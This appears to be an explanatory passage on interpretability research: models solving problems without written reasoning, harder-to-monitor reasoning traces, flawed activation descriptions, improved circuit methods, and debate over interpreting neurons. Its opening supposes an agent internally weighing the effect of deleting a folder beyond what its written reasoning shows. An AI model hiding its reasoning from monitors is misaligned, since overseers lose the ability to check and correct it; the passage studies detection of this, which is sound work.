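Researchers increasingly need evidence from inside models because the models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. An agent that can work out the effect of deleting a folder without writing anything down may test its options internally, where only probes and interventions can detect it.

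Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions of a model's activations sometimes contained false statements about the text the model had read. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage did not mention. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring pieces of text were more likely to be true. But evidence of planning depends on the details. A description could correctly report that the model had considered two routes but wrongly report that it had rejected one. Researchers would need to change the supposed prediction and see whether the choice changed too, as they did with the rhyme.

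The method that Gurnee and colleagues used averages measurements from many positions in the text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of these positions add enough noise to spoil the average. Their improved version discards the worst groups of measurements and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Failing to find a plan with the earlier version would therefore be weak evidence that the model had none.

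For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and showing how the parts work together. Lindsey says the team now concentrates more on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but tools that translate a network's activity into text have improved enough for Anthropic to use them to monitor its models. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

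Some researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up too early on studying individual neurons, the units that produce the activations. In an early image-recognition network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer seemed to have a clear meaning. Cammarata attributes this to fixable design faults, and reports that with ordinary improvements 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in very large models.

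Even if he is right, understanding the neurons would not be enough to show that a network tests its options. Researchers can say what a rat's place cells respond to, but they still disagree about whether the rat uses them to plan.
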